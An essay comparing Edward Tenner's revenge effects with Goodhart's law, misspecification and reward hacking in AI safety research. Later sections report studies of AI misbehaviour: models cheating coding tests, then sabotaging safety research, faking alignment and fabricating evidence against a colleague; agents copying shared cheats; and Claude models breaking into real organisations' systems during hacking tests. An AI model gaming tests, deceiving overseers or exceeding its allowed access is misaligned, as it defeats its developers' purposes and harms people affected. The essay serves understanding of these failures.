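# Edward Tenner's revenge effects and the AI safety ideas of misspecification and Goodhart's law

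## What Tenner means by a revenge effect, and what his historical cases show

Edward Tenner is a historian of technology and a former science editor at Princeton University Press. He is best known for *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), about technologies that defeat the purpose people adopted them for. He calls this a revenge effect. His later books include *The Efficiency Paradox* (2018), on the drawbacks of pursuing efficiency, and *Why the Hindenburg Had a Smoking Lounge* (2025), a collection of essays on unintended consequences.

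AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems doing what people want, describe a failure that looks much the same. A designer gives a system a measurable goal, and the system pursues the measure but fails to achieve what the designer cared about. This is usually summarized as Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. The two failures may share one mechanism or merely resemble each other. To tell which, it helps to start with Tenner's idea, because it is the looser of the two.

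### What counts as a revenge effect

In PSNet's *In Conversation with… Edward Tenner, PhD* (2011), an interview for a US government patient-safety website, Tenner described a revenge effect as a result that "cancels out the reason for doing something". Whether a bad result counts as one therefore depends on the purpose of the action. His usual example, which Douglas Merrill (1999) quotes in a review that shares the title of Tenner's book, *Why Things Bite Back*, is chemotherapy. If the drugs make a patient's hair fall out, that is a side effect, because the patient took them to survive cancer, but if they cause a second cancer as deadly as the first, that is a revenge effect. Filter cigarettes are another example. Smokers who get less nicotine through the filter inhale more deeply, and in Tenner's view they end up about as badly off as before.

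A trade-off, in which people give up one benefit to get another, is not a revenge effect either. Farnam Street's *When Technology Takes Revenge* reproduces Tenner's example, a rule that infants on aircraft must have their own seats. If safety rules push up fares, that is a trade-off. It would be a revenge effect if the extra fare led many families to drive instead, because driving is more dangerous than flying and a rule meant to protect children could end up killing more of them. Tenner presents this case as a hypothetical. A simple breakdown is not a revenge effect either. The physicist James Trefil, in his review *Doing Better, Feeling Worse*, contrasts a flat tyre, which is just bad luck, with a traffic jam, which happens because cars are so convenient that everyone uses them.

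In the book, Tenner blamed reactions that "we could not foresee", but by 2011 he was telling PSNet that people can foresee many of these problems if they use their imagination. The later view seems better, and it implies that a revenge effect doesn't have to be a surprise. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote of "unanticipated" consequences, but unintended consequences can be anticipated. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists think about the harms of their research, points out that people can see an unintended consequence coming and go ahead anyway. Calling it "unintended" can then understate their responsibility.

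The definitions also vary in how bad the effect must be. Tenner's 2011 wording requires it to cancel the benefit. Merrill says it partially negates the benefit, and Farnam Street says it reverses the benefit for at least a small subset of users. Almost any technology has revenge effects on the loosest of these readings, but few do on the strictest. Even the chemotherapy example depends on the reading, because a treatment that saves many patients and gives a few of them a second cancer harms those few but is still a good treatment.

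### Five types and one historical trend

Tenner sorts revenge effects into five types. A rearranging effect moves a problem somewhere else. Air conditioning cools a building but heats the street outside, and Publishers Weekly's notice of *Why Things Bite Back* gives his figure for the subway, where air-conditioned trains warm the platforms by as much as 10°F. A repeating effect cancels the time a device was supposed to save. Better household appliances raised standards of cleanliness, so people spend as long on housework as before, or longer. A recomplicating effect offsets an improvement with new complications. Touch-tone phones were quicker to dial than rotary ones, until voice-mail menus and extra dialling codes took up the time saved. A regenerating effect multiplies the original problem, as when a pesticide kills the susceptible insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed. A recongesting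 effect fills whatever space a technology opens up, as traffic fills ring roads.

These labels classify outcomes, but the causes differ a good deal. The air conditioner heats the platform through physics, and would do so even if nobody reacted. The housework case depends on people changing what they expect of a clean house, and the pesticide case depends on natural selection. One of Spufford's (1996) main complaints, in the London Review of Books, was that such different causes are treated as one phenomenon. He observed that a beetle that survives the spray gains a whole field to eat, whereas nothing in a telephone network benefits from thwarting the people who use it.

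Tenner's general explanation is that modern technologies form complex, "tightly coupled" systems, in which a fault in one part quickly reaches the others. The historian Jackson Lears relays an example in his review, *The Gremlin in the Machine*. Lifeguards can clear a crowded beach when a storm comes, but if the same crowd is in a stadium with gates and turnstiles, one person's fall can start a crush. Tight coupling explains why trouble spreads but not why it should work against the technology's purpose in particular, and Spufford seems right that the book has no general mechanism for that.

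Besides the five types, Tenner makes the historical claim that technology tends to replace acute problems with chronic ones. In *Why Things Bite Back*, a 1997 interview in Invention & Technology, he gave asbestos and fluorocarbons as examples. Theatres hung asbestos curtains to stop catastrophic fires, but asbestos turned out to cause cancer. Chemists developed fluorocarbons to keep refrigerators from exploding, a serious problem in the 1920s, but the new chemicals damaged the ozone layer. He thinks the chronic problem is often harder to fix, because people mobilise against a disaster but not against a slow leak. Merrill quotes him on petroleum seeping out of small storage tanks, which he says became a more serious problem than any of the great oil spills.

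Other cases under this heading are weaker. Spufford describes how, in the late 1970s, lessons from medical evacuation in Vietnam and a federal programme sharply cut the number of Americans who died of serious head injuries before reaching hospital. As a result, many more people now live with severe brain damage. That is a heavy burden, but the purpose was to keep people alive, and it worked, so by Tenner's own test this is a side effect. Trefil makes the same point from his own medical history: surgeons removed his appendix when he was in college, and so he has lived long enough to have knee trouble. Unlike the asbestos, which itself caused the new harm, the surgery did not cause his knee trouble. When sudden deaths fall, chronic complaints make up a larger share of the remaining health problems, whether or not any technology caused them.

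### Burglar alarms in Philadelphia

One of Tenner's cases is the use of automatic security systems in Philadelphia in the early 1990s. According to his figures, quoted by Merrill, the systems made 157,000 calls to the police over three years, of which only 3,000 were real, a false alarm rate of about 98%. Answering the false alarms took the equivalent of fifty-eight full-time officers. The systems gave their owners some protection, but Tenner suggests that by drawing police away they "may have promoted crime elsewhere".

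Two sources support the false alarm rate. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police departments, puts it at 94 to 98% for the great majority of places. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020), three economists who study alarms, put it at 94 to 99%.

The number of calls is less certain. 157,000 calls in three years is about 1,000 a week, but American City & County's *Crying wolf with public safety* reported more than 3,000 false alarms a week in Philadelphia in 1996. It also reported more than 45,000 for that year up to June, or roughly 2,000 a week. Perhaps alarms were spreading fast, or perhaps one of these counts covers a different period from the one stated. The staffing figure also looks odd if the 157,000 calls were spread over three years. If an officer works 2,000 hours a year, fifty-eight officers for some 51,000 false calls a year means more than two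 officer-hours per call, which is a lot for checking a door, even when two cars respond.

None of this shows that wasted police time led to more crime, which is the most important step in the argument. To establish that, someone would have to find out what the fifty-eight officers would otherwise have done, how much crime that would have prevented, and how many burglaries the alarms deterred. Tenner's figures cover none of these, and he acknowledges the uncertainty by writing "may." Blackstone and colleagues conclude that alarms benefit communities on net, even though nearly all police responses to them are wasted. They call alarms the single most effective measure for deterring and detecting burglary, but estimate that solving the problem of wasted responses could free resources equivalent to 35,000 American police officers. The wasted police time is therefore probably best described as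 a very expensive side effect. It may have become a revenge effect in cities with few officers to spare, but nobody has shown that this happened in Philadelphia.

Alarm companies lead their customers to expect a police response, although the companies have no link to the police, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Blackstone and colleagues class a response to a false alarm as a private good, but the public pays for it, including neighbours who own no alarm. Each owner gets roughly what he bought, so whether the alarms have failed in their purpose depends on whether one takes the owner's point of view or the city's.

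### How much the cases prove

Spufford thought this was a general weakness, because the line between a side effect and a revenge effect depends on how one describes the intention. One of Tenner's examples is that better equipment and sports medicine have made sport more boring. That is a revenge effect only if the point was to make sport exciting. For an athlete who bought a better racket to win more matches, it is just a side effect. The "paperless office", another of Tenner's favourite examples, has the same problem. Forecasters said that networked computers would do away with paper, but offices printed more than ever. Yet Tenner himself told Invention & Technology that the companies that sold office equipment were promoting paper as much as paperlessness. Hewlett-Packard was making faster laser printers, so more printing was not a failure of its plans.

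Lears made a related political objection. He pointed out that when a company brings in computers and lays off thousands of office workers, the layoffs are not a revenge effect by Tenner's definition, because the company bought the computers to cut costs. The concept covers only technologies that fail the people who chose them, so it leaves out those that serve these people well and harm everybody else. Lears also thought Tenner gave too little attention to ownership and power in general.

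Tenner's book grew out of a folder of clippings that he began in the 1980s and labelled "Pushing the Envelope". He told Invention & Technology that much social science starts from a theory and looks for evidence to test it, whereas he started from behaviour that had no name and then looked for theory. This method is good for discovering mechanisms, since one well-documented case is enough to show that insects evolve resistance to a spray. But it doesn't reveal much about how common a mechanism is, because he added items to the folder when something had backfired, not when a technology had worked. Lears reads Tenner as holding that technological developments "nearly always" have revenge effects. To support that claim, someone would have to list technologies before knowing how they turned out, fix the purpose of each in advance, and count how many had revenge effects, which no number of clippings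 can replace.

In road safety, claims of revenge effects can be checked against statistics. Antilock brakes helped prompt Tenner's work on the subject, because he noticed that the early buyers tended to be risk-takers who used the brakes to drive faster. But he disagrees with some risk analysts who argued that safety devices are futile in general because riskier behaviour cancels the gains. He told PSNet that seat belts do reduce deaths and injuries, while the record of antilock brakes is less clear. In a passage from his latest book that appears in Harvard Magazine's *Essays from Edward Tenner* (2025), he acknowledges, to his credit, that the statistics count against the analysts' argument as a general long-term rule, though it may hold while a device is new. Road safety is about the best evidence in his own work that a vivid case of backfiring can mislead people about the average effect.

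Trefil noticed something similar in the book's discussion of natural disasters. Tenner argues that better forecasts and building codes make people more willing to build where hurricanes and earthquakes strike. He then cites data showing that such disasters kill far more people in poor countries than in industrialised ones, which doesn't contradict his argument but does weaken it.

Eugene Rosa, who taught the book to undergraduates at Washington State University, accused Tenner of a "lopsided asymmetry" in a letter that appeared in Invention & Technology's *When Readers Bite Back* (1997). The book gave good surprises little room and an awkward name, "reverse revenge" effects. Rosa argued that people are just as bad at predicting good surprises as bad ones, so explaining revenge effects requires understanding both.

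In a reply printed by the magazine, Tenner conceded that he had emphasised harmful surprises over happy accidents. He said this was partly because of length and partly because James Burke's television series and book *Connections* had already covered happy accidents. He promised a sequel with more of them, such as the gold-tipped cigarettes of Weimar Germany, whose makers needed to bind gold particles more firmly to paper and so helped bring about magnetic recording tape. But he maintained that these are a different kind of effect, since lucky accidents come from people responding creatively to the unexpected, while revenge effects come from the limits of human imagination in modelling how technical, biological and social systems interact.

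That distinction between causes is fair, but it doesn't help with the tally, since anyone who asks whether technology has done more good than harm has to count the lucky accidents too. Tenner kept collecting them. In the 1997 interview he described the Rolamite, a roller device from the 1960s that proved second best at almost everything and then, decades later, was used in just about every car airbag. In 2011 PSNet reported that he was completing a book on positive unintended consequences, and the National Endowment for the Humanities profile *Edward Tenner* describes him as finishing one. He has published two books since 2011, *The Efficiency Paradox* and the 2025 essays, and neither is presented as a book on that subject.

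### The terms AI safety researchers use

Much of the argument over Tenner's cases arises because nobody wrote down the purpose. People who train AI systems have to write it down as an objective, usually a number for the system to increase. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, that number is the reward. The objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, as clicks are for a reader's interest. Misspecification is the gap between the objective and what the designers want. Specification gaming is meeting an objective as written while missing its intent, and reward hacking is the form of it in which an AI system gets a high reward or score without doing the intended task. Optimisation pressure is how hard a person, an institution or an algorithm pushes the measure up.

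*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives the example of recommendation algorithms that optimise for clicks and so spread clickbait and misinformation. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), reward hacking often happens whether designers write the objective in code or have the system learn it from data. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can translate a developer's intent perfectly into a formal objective, which would make some misspecification inevitable.

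The comparison between these failures and Tenner's cases is this reference's own. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) makes a similar one, comparing proxies that lead to results nobody wanted with the work of scientists and engineers who set out to modernise the world and unintentionally increased pollution and hastened climate change.

Tenner and AI safety researchers use "side effect" differently. For Tenner, a side effect is an unwanted consequence that leaves the purpose intact. AI safety researchers use "negative side effect" for damage that a system does to things its objective does not mention, whether or not the system achieves its purpose. The usage goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues. In a passage quoted in *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), they warned that an objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly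 express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

The two usages can therefore classify the same accident differently. Summers Stay (2018), in *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, borrows an example from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour, endangering pedestrians. If it hits one, that is a negative side effect in the AI safety sense, because the instruction left pedestrians out. In Tenner's terms, it is a side effect if the owner bought the car to get to places quickly. It is a revenge effect if a city brought in self-driving cars to make its streets safer and they then hit more pedestrians than human drivers had.

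## How Goodhart's law explains some revenge effects and not others

A revenge effect is a bad outcome, whereas Goodhart's law is, strictly speaking, about a measure. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart warned that any observed statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the familiar version about measures that become targets. Neither version implies that the thing people care about gets worse. Exam results can become a poor guide to a school for parents while the teaching stays as good as it was. Goodhart's law can explain a revenge effect only if something else also goes wrong, and a small body of theory now gives a fairly clear idea of what that is.

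### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting the highest scores also selects for luck, so the pupil who comes top in one exam will probably do a little worse in the next. In the extremal variant, the measure reaches values at which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a gale stronger than it was designed for. In the causal variant, acting on the measure changes its link to the goal, so a teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the marks without teaching the pupils anything. In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure for their own ends, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

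Of these examples, only the cobra story, which may be a legend, clearly ends worse than it began, with more cobras than before the bounty. The pupil who came top is still a good pupil, and altering the marks doesn't change how much pupils have learned. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss a teacher who trains pupils in general exam technique. They note that a lot of this training may achieve less than a little, but the outcome need not be worse than with no training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that the four mechanisms don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that optimising harder always does harm.

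### Disappointment and backfire

Two small calculations show the difference. Suppose an employer scores job applicants, and each score is the applicant's true ability plus an independent error. Ability and error both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Ability then accounts for half of the variance in scores, so an applicant who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2. An employer who takes the 4 at face value will be disappointed. But hiring at random would give an average ability of 0, so the score is still useful, and an applicant who scores 6 is a better choice, with an expected ability of 3.

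Suppose a school raises its test scores by x points, and its pupils' gain in real learning is x − 0.05x². The second term stands for everything that test practice displaces, and it grows faster than the first. The gain in learning peaks at 5 when x is 10. At x = 15 it has fallen to 3.75, so the school has gone too far, but its pupils are still better off than if it had done nothing. The gain is zero at x = 20 and −6.25 at x = 25. Only this last result is a revenge effect, because the pupils would have learned more if the school had not tried to raise its scores. The school could not detect the decline from its test scores, which rise throughout.

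### When theory predicts backfire

The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* calls it "surprisingly non-trivial" to get the second pattern from a measure that is nearly right, because if the measure is just the goal plus noise, optimising it more still tends to help.

If the error in a measure is independent of the true value, a good option is always at least as likely as a bad one to score above any cutoff. The options above the cutoff are therefore, on average, at least as good as the whole pool. Selecting them may waste effort, but on average it can't give a worse result than choosing at random.

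How much selecting on a measure helps the goal depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied what happens to the goal as selection gets stricter, mostly assuming that the error is independent of the goal. If both the goal and the error follow a bell curve, the goal keeps improving. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that it is occasionally enormous, stricter selection first improves the goal and then makes it fall sharply, back to the average for the whole pool, because very high scores are by then almost entirely error.

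Their rule of thumb for such cases is that even if a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, which is very high for social science, it may be counterproductive to select more strictly than the top 49%. Picking the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too strict if the goal is heavy-tailed too, because then some high scores come from options that really are outstanding. In one such example, with a very accurate measure, stricter selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

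El-Mhamdi and Hoang define the strong form of Goodhart's law as the case where pushing the measure further harms the goal. This is a weaker condition than Tenner's, since the goal in their example never ends up below where it started. To produce that outcome, they had to drop the assumption of independence. In their worst case, worse options have heavier-tailed errors, but the average error and its variance are the same for every option, so checking those two figures would not reveal the problem. Strict selection then favours terrible options, and the expected goal falls without limit. Choosing a fund manager by last year's return would work like this if the worst managers made the wildest bets.

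Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, looked more closely at dependence between the goal and the error. They call the outcome benign if the measure stops being informative at the top but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. When the goal and the error both follow the bell curve, the outcome is benign even if they are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error. (Without that condition, the measure could be negatively correlated with the goal from the start, which would make it a poor measure to choose.) For the strong form, they give an example in which the goal can't go below 0 and averages 1, and low values of the goal tend to come with large errors. Optimising the measure pushes the goal towards 0, which is a revenge effect. Surprisingly, the goal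 falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. So heavy tails alone are not a reliable gauge of danger, and it matters more whether the measure overrates the worst options most.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied similar mathematics to chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot to score well with a reward model, a second system trained to predict human ratings, and penalise it for straying from its original behaviour. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty by producing a few wildly overrated answers, yet be no more useful than before training. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, training can make it as useful as one likes. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, but they doubt that the errors are independent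 in practice.

Despite its name, catastrophic Goodhart only returns the system to where it started. Tenner's filter cigarettes had a similar result. Ending up back at the start is still a loss in practice, because training costs money, which the theorems leave out.

An earlier result does not depend on random error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a machine whose objective omits something people value. Because everything competes for limited resources, the machine eventually gets more of what its objective includes by taking resources from what the objective omits. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but can include only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, users gain at first but end up worse off than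 at the start.

The theorem is more general, and under its assumptions people end up as badly off as one cares to specify. It assumes that the objective never changes, that the machine keeps optimising it indefinitely, and that at least one omitted good can fall far enough to do serious damage. It also assumes that trade-offs eventually stop being worth making, for instance because each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. The test-score example has the same structure, and its squared term corresponds to whatever the objective omits. The harm is no longer guaranteed if the machine can't affect the omitted goods. Nor is it guaranteed if people keep revising the objective, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up.

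*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* similarly concludes that a sufficiently capable agent with a proxy reward does worse than one that knows nothing about its designers' wishes, unless the designers can convey an astronomical amount of information about what they want. But for any amount of information, some proxy produces good results if the agent's abilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

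*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. The first claim goes further than the theorems, which show what conditions backfire requires but not how often real measures meet them. The second claim is better supported if the proxy is the only evidence available, since in the school example nothing special happens to the scores at x = 10.

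### Matching Tenner's five types

Regenerating effects fit Goodhart's law best. The insects that survive a pesticide are like the bred cobras, because in both cases the intervention rewards whatever defeats it. The cobra bounty would itself count as a regenerating effect, since it multiplied the snakes. A review in the Iowa City Public Library catalogue mentions another of Tenner's cases with the same structure, in which overusing antibiotics leads to resistant bacteria. But the insects aren't deliberately gaming a measure. The farmer wants dead insects, so in the first year a count of them accurately measures what he wants. The count becomes a faulty proxy only if he uses this year's kill to judge how well the spray will work in ten years.

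Rearranging effects are closer to negative side effects in the AI safety sense, and to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted goods. The thermostat in an air-conditioned train doesn't measure the temperature on the platform. This doesn't fit Goodhart's law well, because the thermometer in the carriage remains accurate. Football helmets, which the same catalogue review links to a rise in neck and spine injuries, fit slightly better. A league that judged helmets only by head injuries could record a success even as neck and spine injuries rose.

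Recomplicating effects are a mixed group. The time it takes to dial was a reasonable proxy for the time it takes to reach someone, until companies put voice menus behind the keypad. The companies acted for their own reasons, as in an adversarial case, but they weren't trying to exploit anyone's measure of dialling speed. In a more recent example, Tenner told Knowledge at Wharton that electronic medical records were supposed to end costly misreadings of doctors' handwriting, but shifted much of the work of entering data onto doctors and their staff. He allowed that people may simply be doing it badly. This is another case of omission if planners counted the errors avoided but not the doctors' hours.

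Goodhart's law fits repeating and recongesting effects least naturally. A washing machine saves time on each load, but people then wash more often because they expect cleaner clothes. They aren't relying on a misleading measure, and they may well have wanted the cleaner clothes. Those clothes would have to count as a mistake for this to be causal Goodhart, with time per load as a proxy for total housework and the machine changing the link between the two.

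Whether Goodhart's law helps explain traffic depends on whether one takes the driver's point of view or the planner's. Each driver on the ring road measures the right thing, his own journey time. The road still fills up because many users share it and none of them bears the delay he causes others, so better measurement wouldn't help. For a planner who assumed that more road would mean faster journeys, however, the case resembles causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a builder who relies on a model of wind speed and puts up so many windmills that they change the wind.

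None of Tenner's five types of revenge effect corresponds to regressional Goodhart, in which a high score overstates the true value because it was partly luck. This is expected because Tenner collected cases in which a technology changed something, and regressional Goodhart can occur without any change in the world.

### Too much efficiency

Tenner came closer to the AI researchers' subject in *The Efficiency Paradox*. Its central argument, he said on unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 114*, is that excessive short-run efficiency "makes us less efficient in the long run". He told KJZZ (2019) that he is "all for" efficiency, but he objects that managers who concentrate on short-term metrics leave no room for the experiments and failures that bring benefits later. He says that twenty publishers turned down Harry Potter because it didn't look like earlier successes, and that software trained on those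 successes would probably have rejected *Moby Dick*. These stories have the same weakness as his folder of clippings. To judge whether the publishers' rule was bad, we would also need to know about all the strange manuscripts they were right to refuse.

Tenner is also openly hostile to managing by numbers. *Effective Learning is Inefficient*, a Ramapo College review of the book, lists "perverse behavior from quantitative indicators" among his seven sins of excessive efficiency, with teaching to the test as an example. In an endorsement on the publisher's page for Jerry Muller's *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), Tenner writes that quantification was "once only a tool" and "has become a cult". Muller, a historian, argues that rewarding measured performance encourages people to game the numbers, and that surgical scorecards may increase deaths. He also gives cases in which metrics did good as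 a complement to experienced judgment.

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein described nearly the same pattern in a 2022 essay, apparently without drawing on Tenner. His "strong version of Goodhart's law" holds that if people optimise a proxy effectively enough, the goal stops improving and then becomes much worse than if they had done nothing. This is a third meaning of "strong", and the closest to a revenge effect. He bases it on overfitting, in which an AI system learns its training examples so closely that it gets worse on new ones. He illustrated this by fitting curves to ten data points. A model with four adjustable parameters was too simple to hit every point but gave a sensible curve, while one with ten hit them all by swinging wildly in between.

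Tenner and Sohl-Dickstein mean different things by efficiency. Tenner defines it, in a passage quoted by RealClearBooks' *The Efficiency Paradox* (2018), as producing things with "a minimum of waste", while Sohl-Dickstein means being good at pushing up a proxy. A publisher could measure exactly the right thing, its profits over twenty years, and still miss Harry Potter because it never tried anything odd. That is a failure to explore, which can happen without a faulty proxy. The two accounts are closest on hiring. Tenner told Publishers Weekly that a firm can use data to find its best salespeople and build a very effective team of similar people, who may all be unprepared when the market changes. This is overfitting in almost the technical sense, because the firm has fitted its staff to past conditions.

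The analogy has limits. Sohl-Dickstein's largest model, with 10,000 parameters, fitted all ten points with a smooth curve and did better than the middle one, but Goodhart's law implies that a capable enough agent with the wrong reward does harm. Both can be true, because a curve can pass through every training point and still predict new ones well, while a school that has to choose between test practice and teaching can't maximise both. More capability helps only when the proxy and the goal don't conflict. Sohl-Dickstein says it would be a terrible idea to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing the wrong goals.

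Some of Tenner's and Sohl-Dickstein's remedies are nearly the same. Tenner recommends what he calls creative waste and serendipity, such as browsing in a bookshop without a purpose. Sohl-Dickstein recommends adding noise, and suggests that competitive schools and employers choose partly by lottery, with better odds for higher-ranked candidates. Applicants would then waste less effort on polishing their applications, and an unlikely candidate would occasionally succeed in an unusual way, which is Tenner's point about Harry Potter. Tenner's "desirable difficulty", such as having to paraphrase when taking notes by hand, is a bit like the small costs that Sohl-Dickstein would attach to sending email or filing lawsuits, though Tenner's aim is to improve learning and Sohl-Dickstein's is to discourage excess.

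But adding randomness also makes a score less informative. If the employer in the first calculation doubled the variance of the error, a score of 4 would imply an expected ability of only about 1.3, down from 2. Added noise makes sense when people are gaming a measure or when a system has fitted the past too closely. If a score's only problem is imprecision, the remedy is to discount it or measure more carefully.

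Early stopping has no real equivalent in Tenner's work. Engineers test a model on examples held back from training and stop when its performance on them starts to decline, even if the training score is still rising. In the school example, this would mean occasionally giving pupils a test that nobody had prepared them for, and cutting back on test practice at about x = 10. Tenner relies on people's awareness and common sense, like that of a driver who follows a navigation app but notices when it makes a mistake. That works when the driver can see the mistake. Early stopping can catch less obvious problems, but only if someone can check results against the real goal in time, and many of Tenner's chronic problems took decades to show up.

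## What experiments and incidents with AI systems show

People warned about misspecified objectives long before anyone had built a system that could exploit one. In a 1949 draft essay for the New York Times, the mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted that machines would do what we ask and not what we ought to ask, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. In 1960 he added that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets for points without finishing the race. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the same year, listed reward hacking among five problems for researchers to work on.

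### From cheating to other misconduct

The boat agent's cheating affected nothing outside its game, but in November 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported cheating that had wider effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on some of Anthropic's own coding tasks, choosing ones where a program could pass the tests without solving the problem. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and faking agreement with its developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment."

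In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result with an open model, Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training. They then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model working as a trading assistant could expand its own role by fabricating evidence that a human colleague had broken financial rules. Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to.

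Both teams found that they could prevent most of the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. One version of the instruction read "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". In Jose and Stastny's runs, the model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct score was about the same as that of models that had never learned to.

The misspecified reward, the part of this result that fits Goodhart's law, explains why the model cheats. It doesn't explain why the model frames a colleague, because most of the other misconduct disappears under the new instructions even though the reward is just as faulty. The model seems to have learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor, and the instructions break that association. A developer who wants a good programmer and gets one that fakes its results and sabotages other work has clearly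 defeated the purpose, which meets Tenner's test. But the researchers deliberately chose exploitable tasks, so these experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

Attempts to replicate the spread have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found only some of the wider misconduct and no measurable benefit from the changed instructions. A comment on their post points out that low rates of misconduct and wide error bars make the finding about instructions hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a model that cheated without becoming seriously misaligned.

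The instructions may also hide some of the misconduct. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on examples of bad behaviour with similar instructions attached. The models behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instructions, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when the training was more like Anthropic's. They found the same pattern after diluting bad examples with good ones. A model trained on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes, gave no bad answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were bad.

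Jose and Stastny tried a more ambitious fix, which made the misconduct worse. Before the coding tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to endorse this view and defended it when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. This is a revenge effect even in the strictest sense, although the evidence comes from a handful of runs on one model. Their checks on the model's stated beliefs did not reveal the problem, since by those measures the fix had worked.

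### Cheating that passes between agents

Cheating can also spread between models after training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording each experiment's design and predictions in advance. An agent here is one working session of a model, and about four-fifths of the agents used the same OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so it could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

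Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. One sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, caused the increase. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

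Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats but left them in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, with one cheater planted in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

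Cheating did not carry over reliably to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

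The objective was clearly misspecified, because the automatic check accepted what the instructions prohibited. It is less clear whether the shared record defeated its purpose. People give agents a shared record so that the agents can build on one another's work, and here the agents built on a cheat. But no honest solution could pass the check, so the record had no accepted good work to spread. In a real project, a shared record would spread both good work and cheats, and it would be a revenge effect only if the cheating did more harm than the sharing did good.

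### Safety tests that led to break-ins

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations. All four happened during tests of how well the models could hack, which the company runs before release because it considers that ability dangerous. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access and did not say which systems were off limits. An outside company had built the test set-up, and an error in it left the model connected to the internet.

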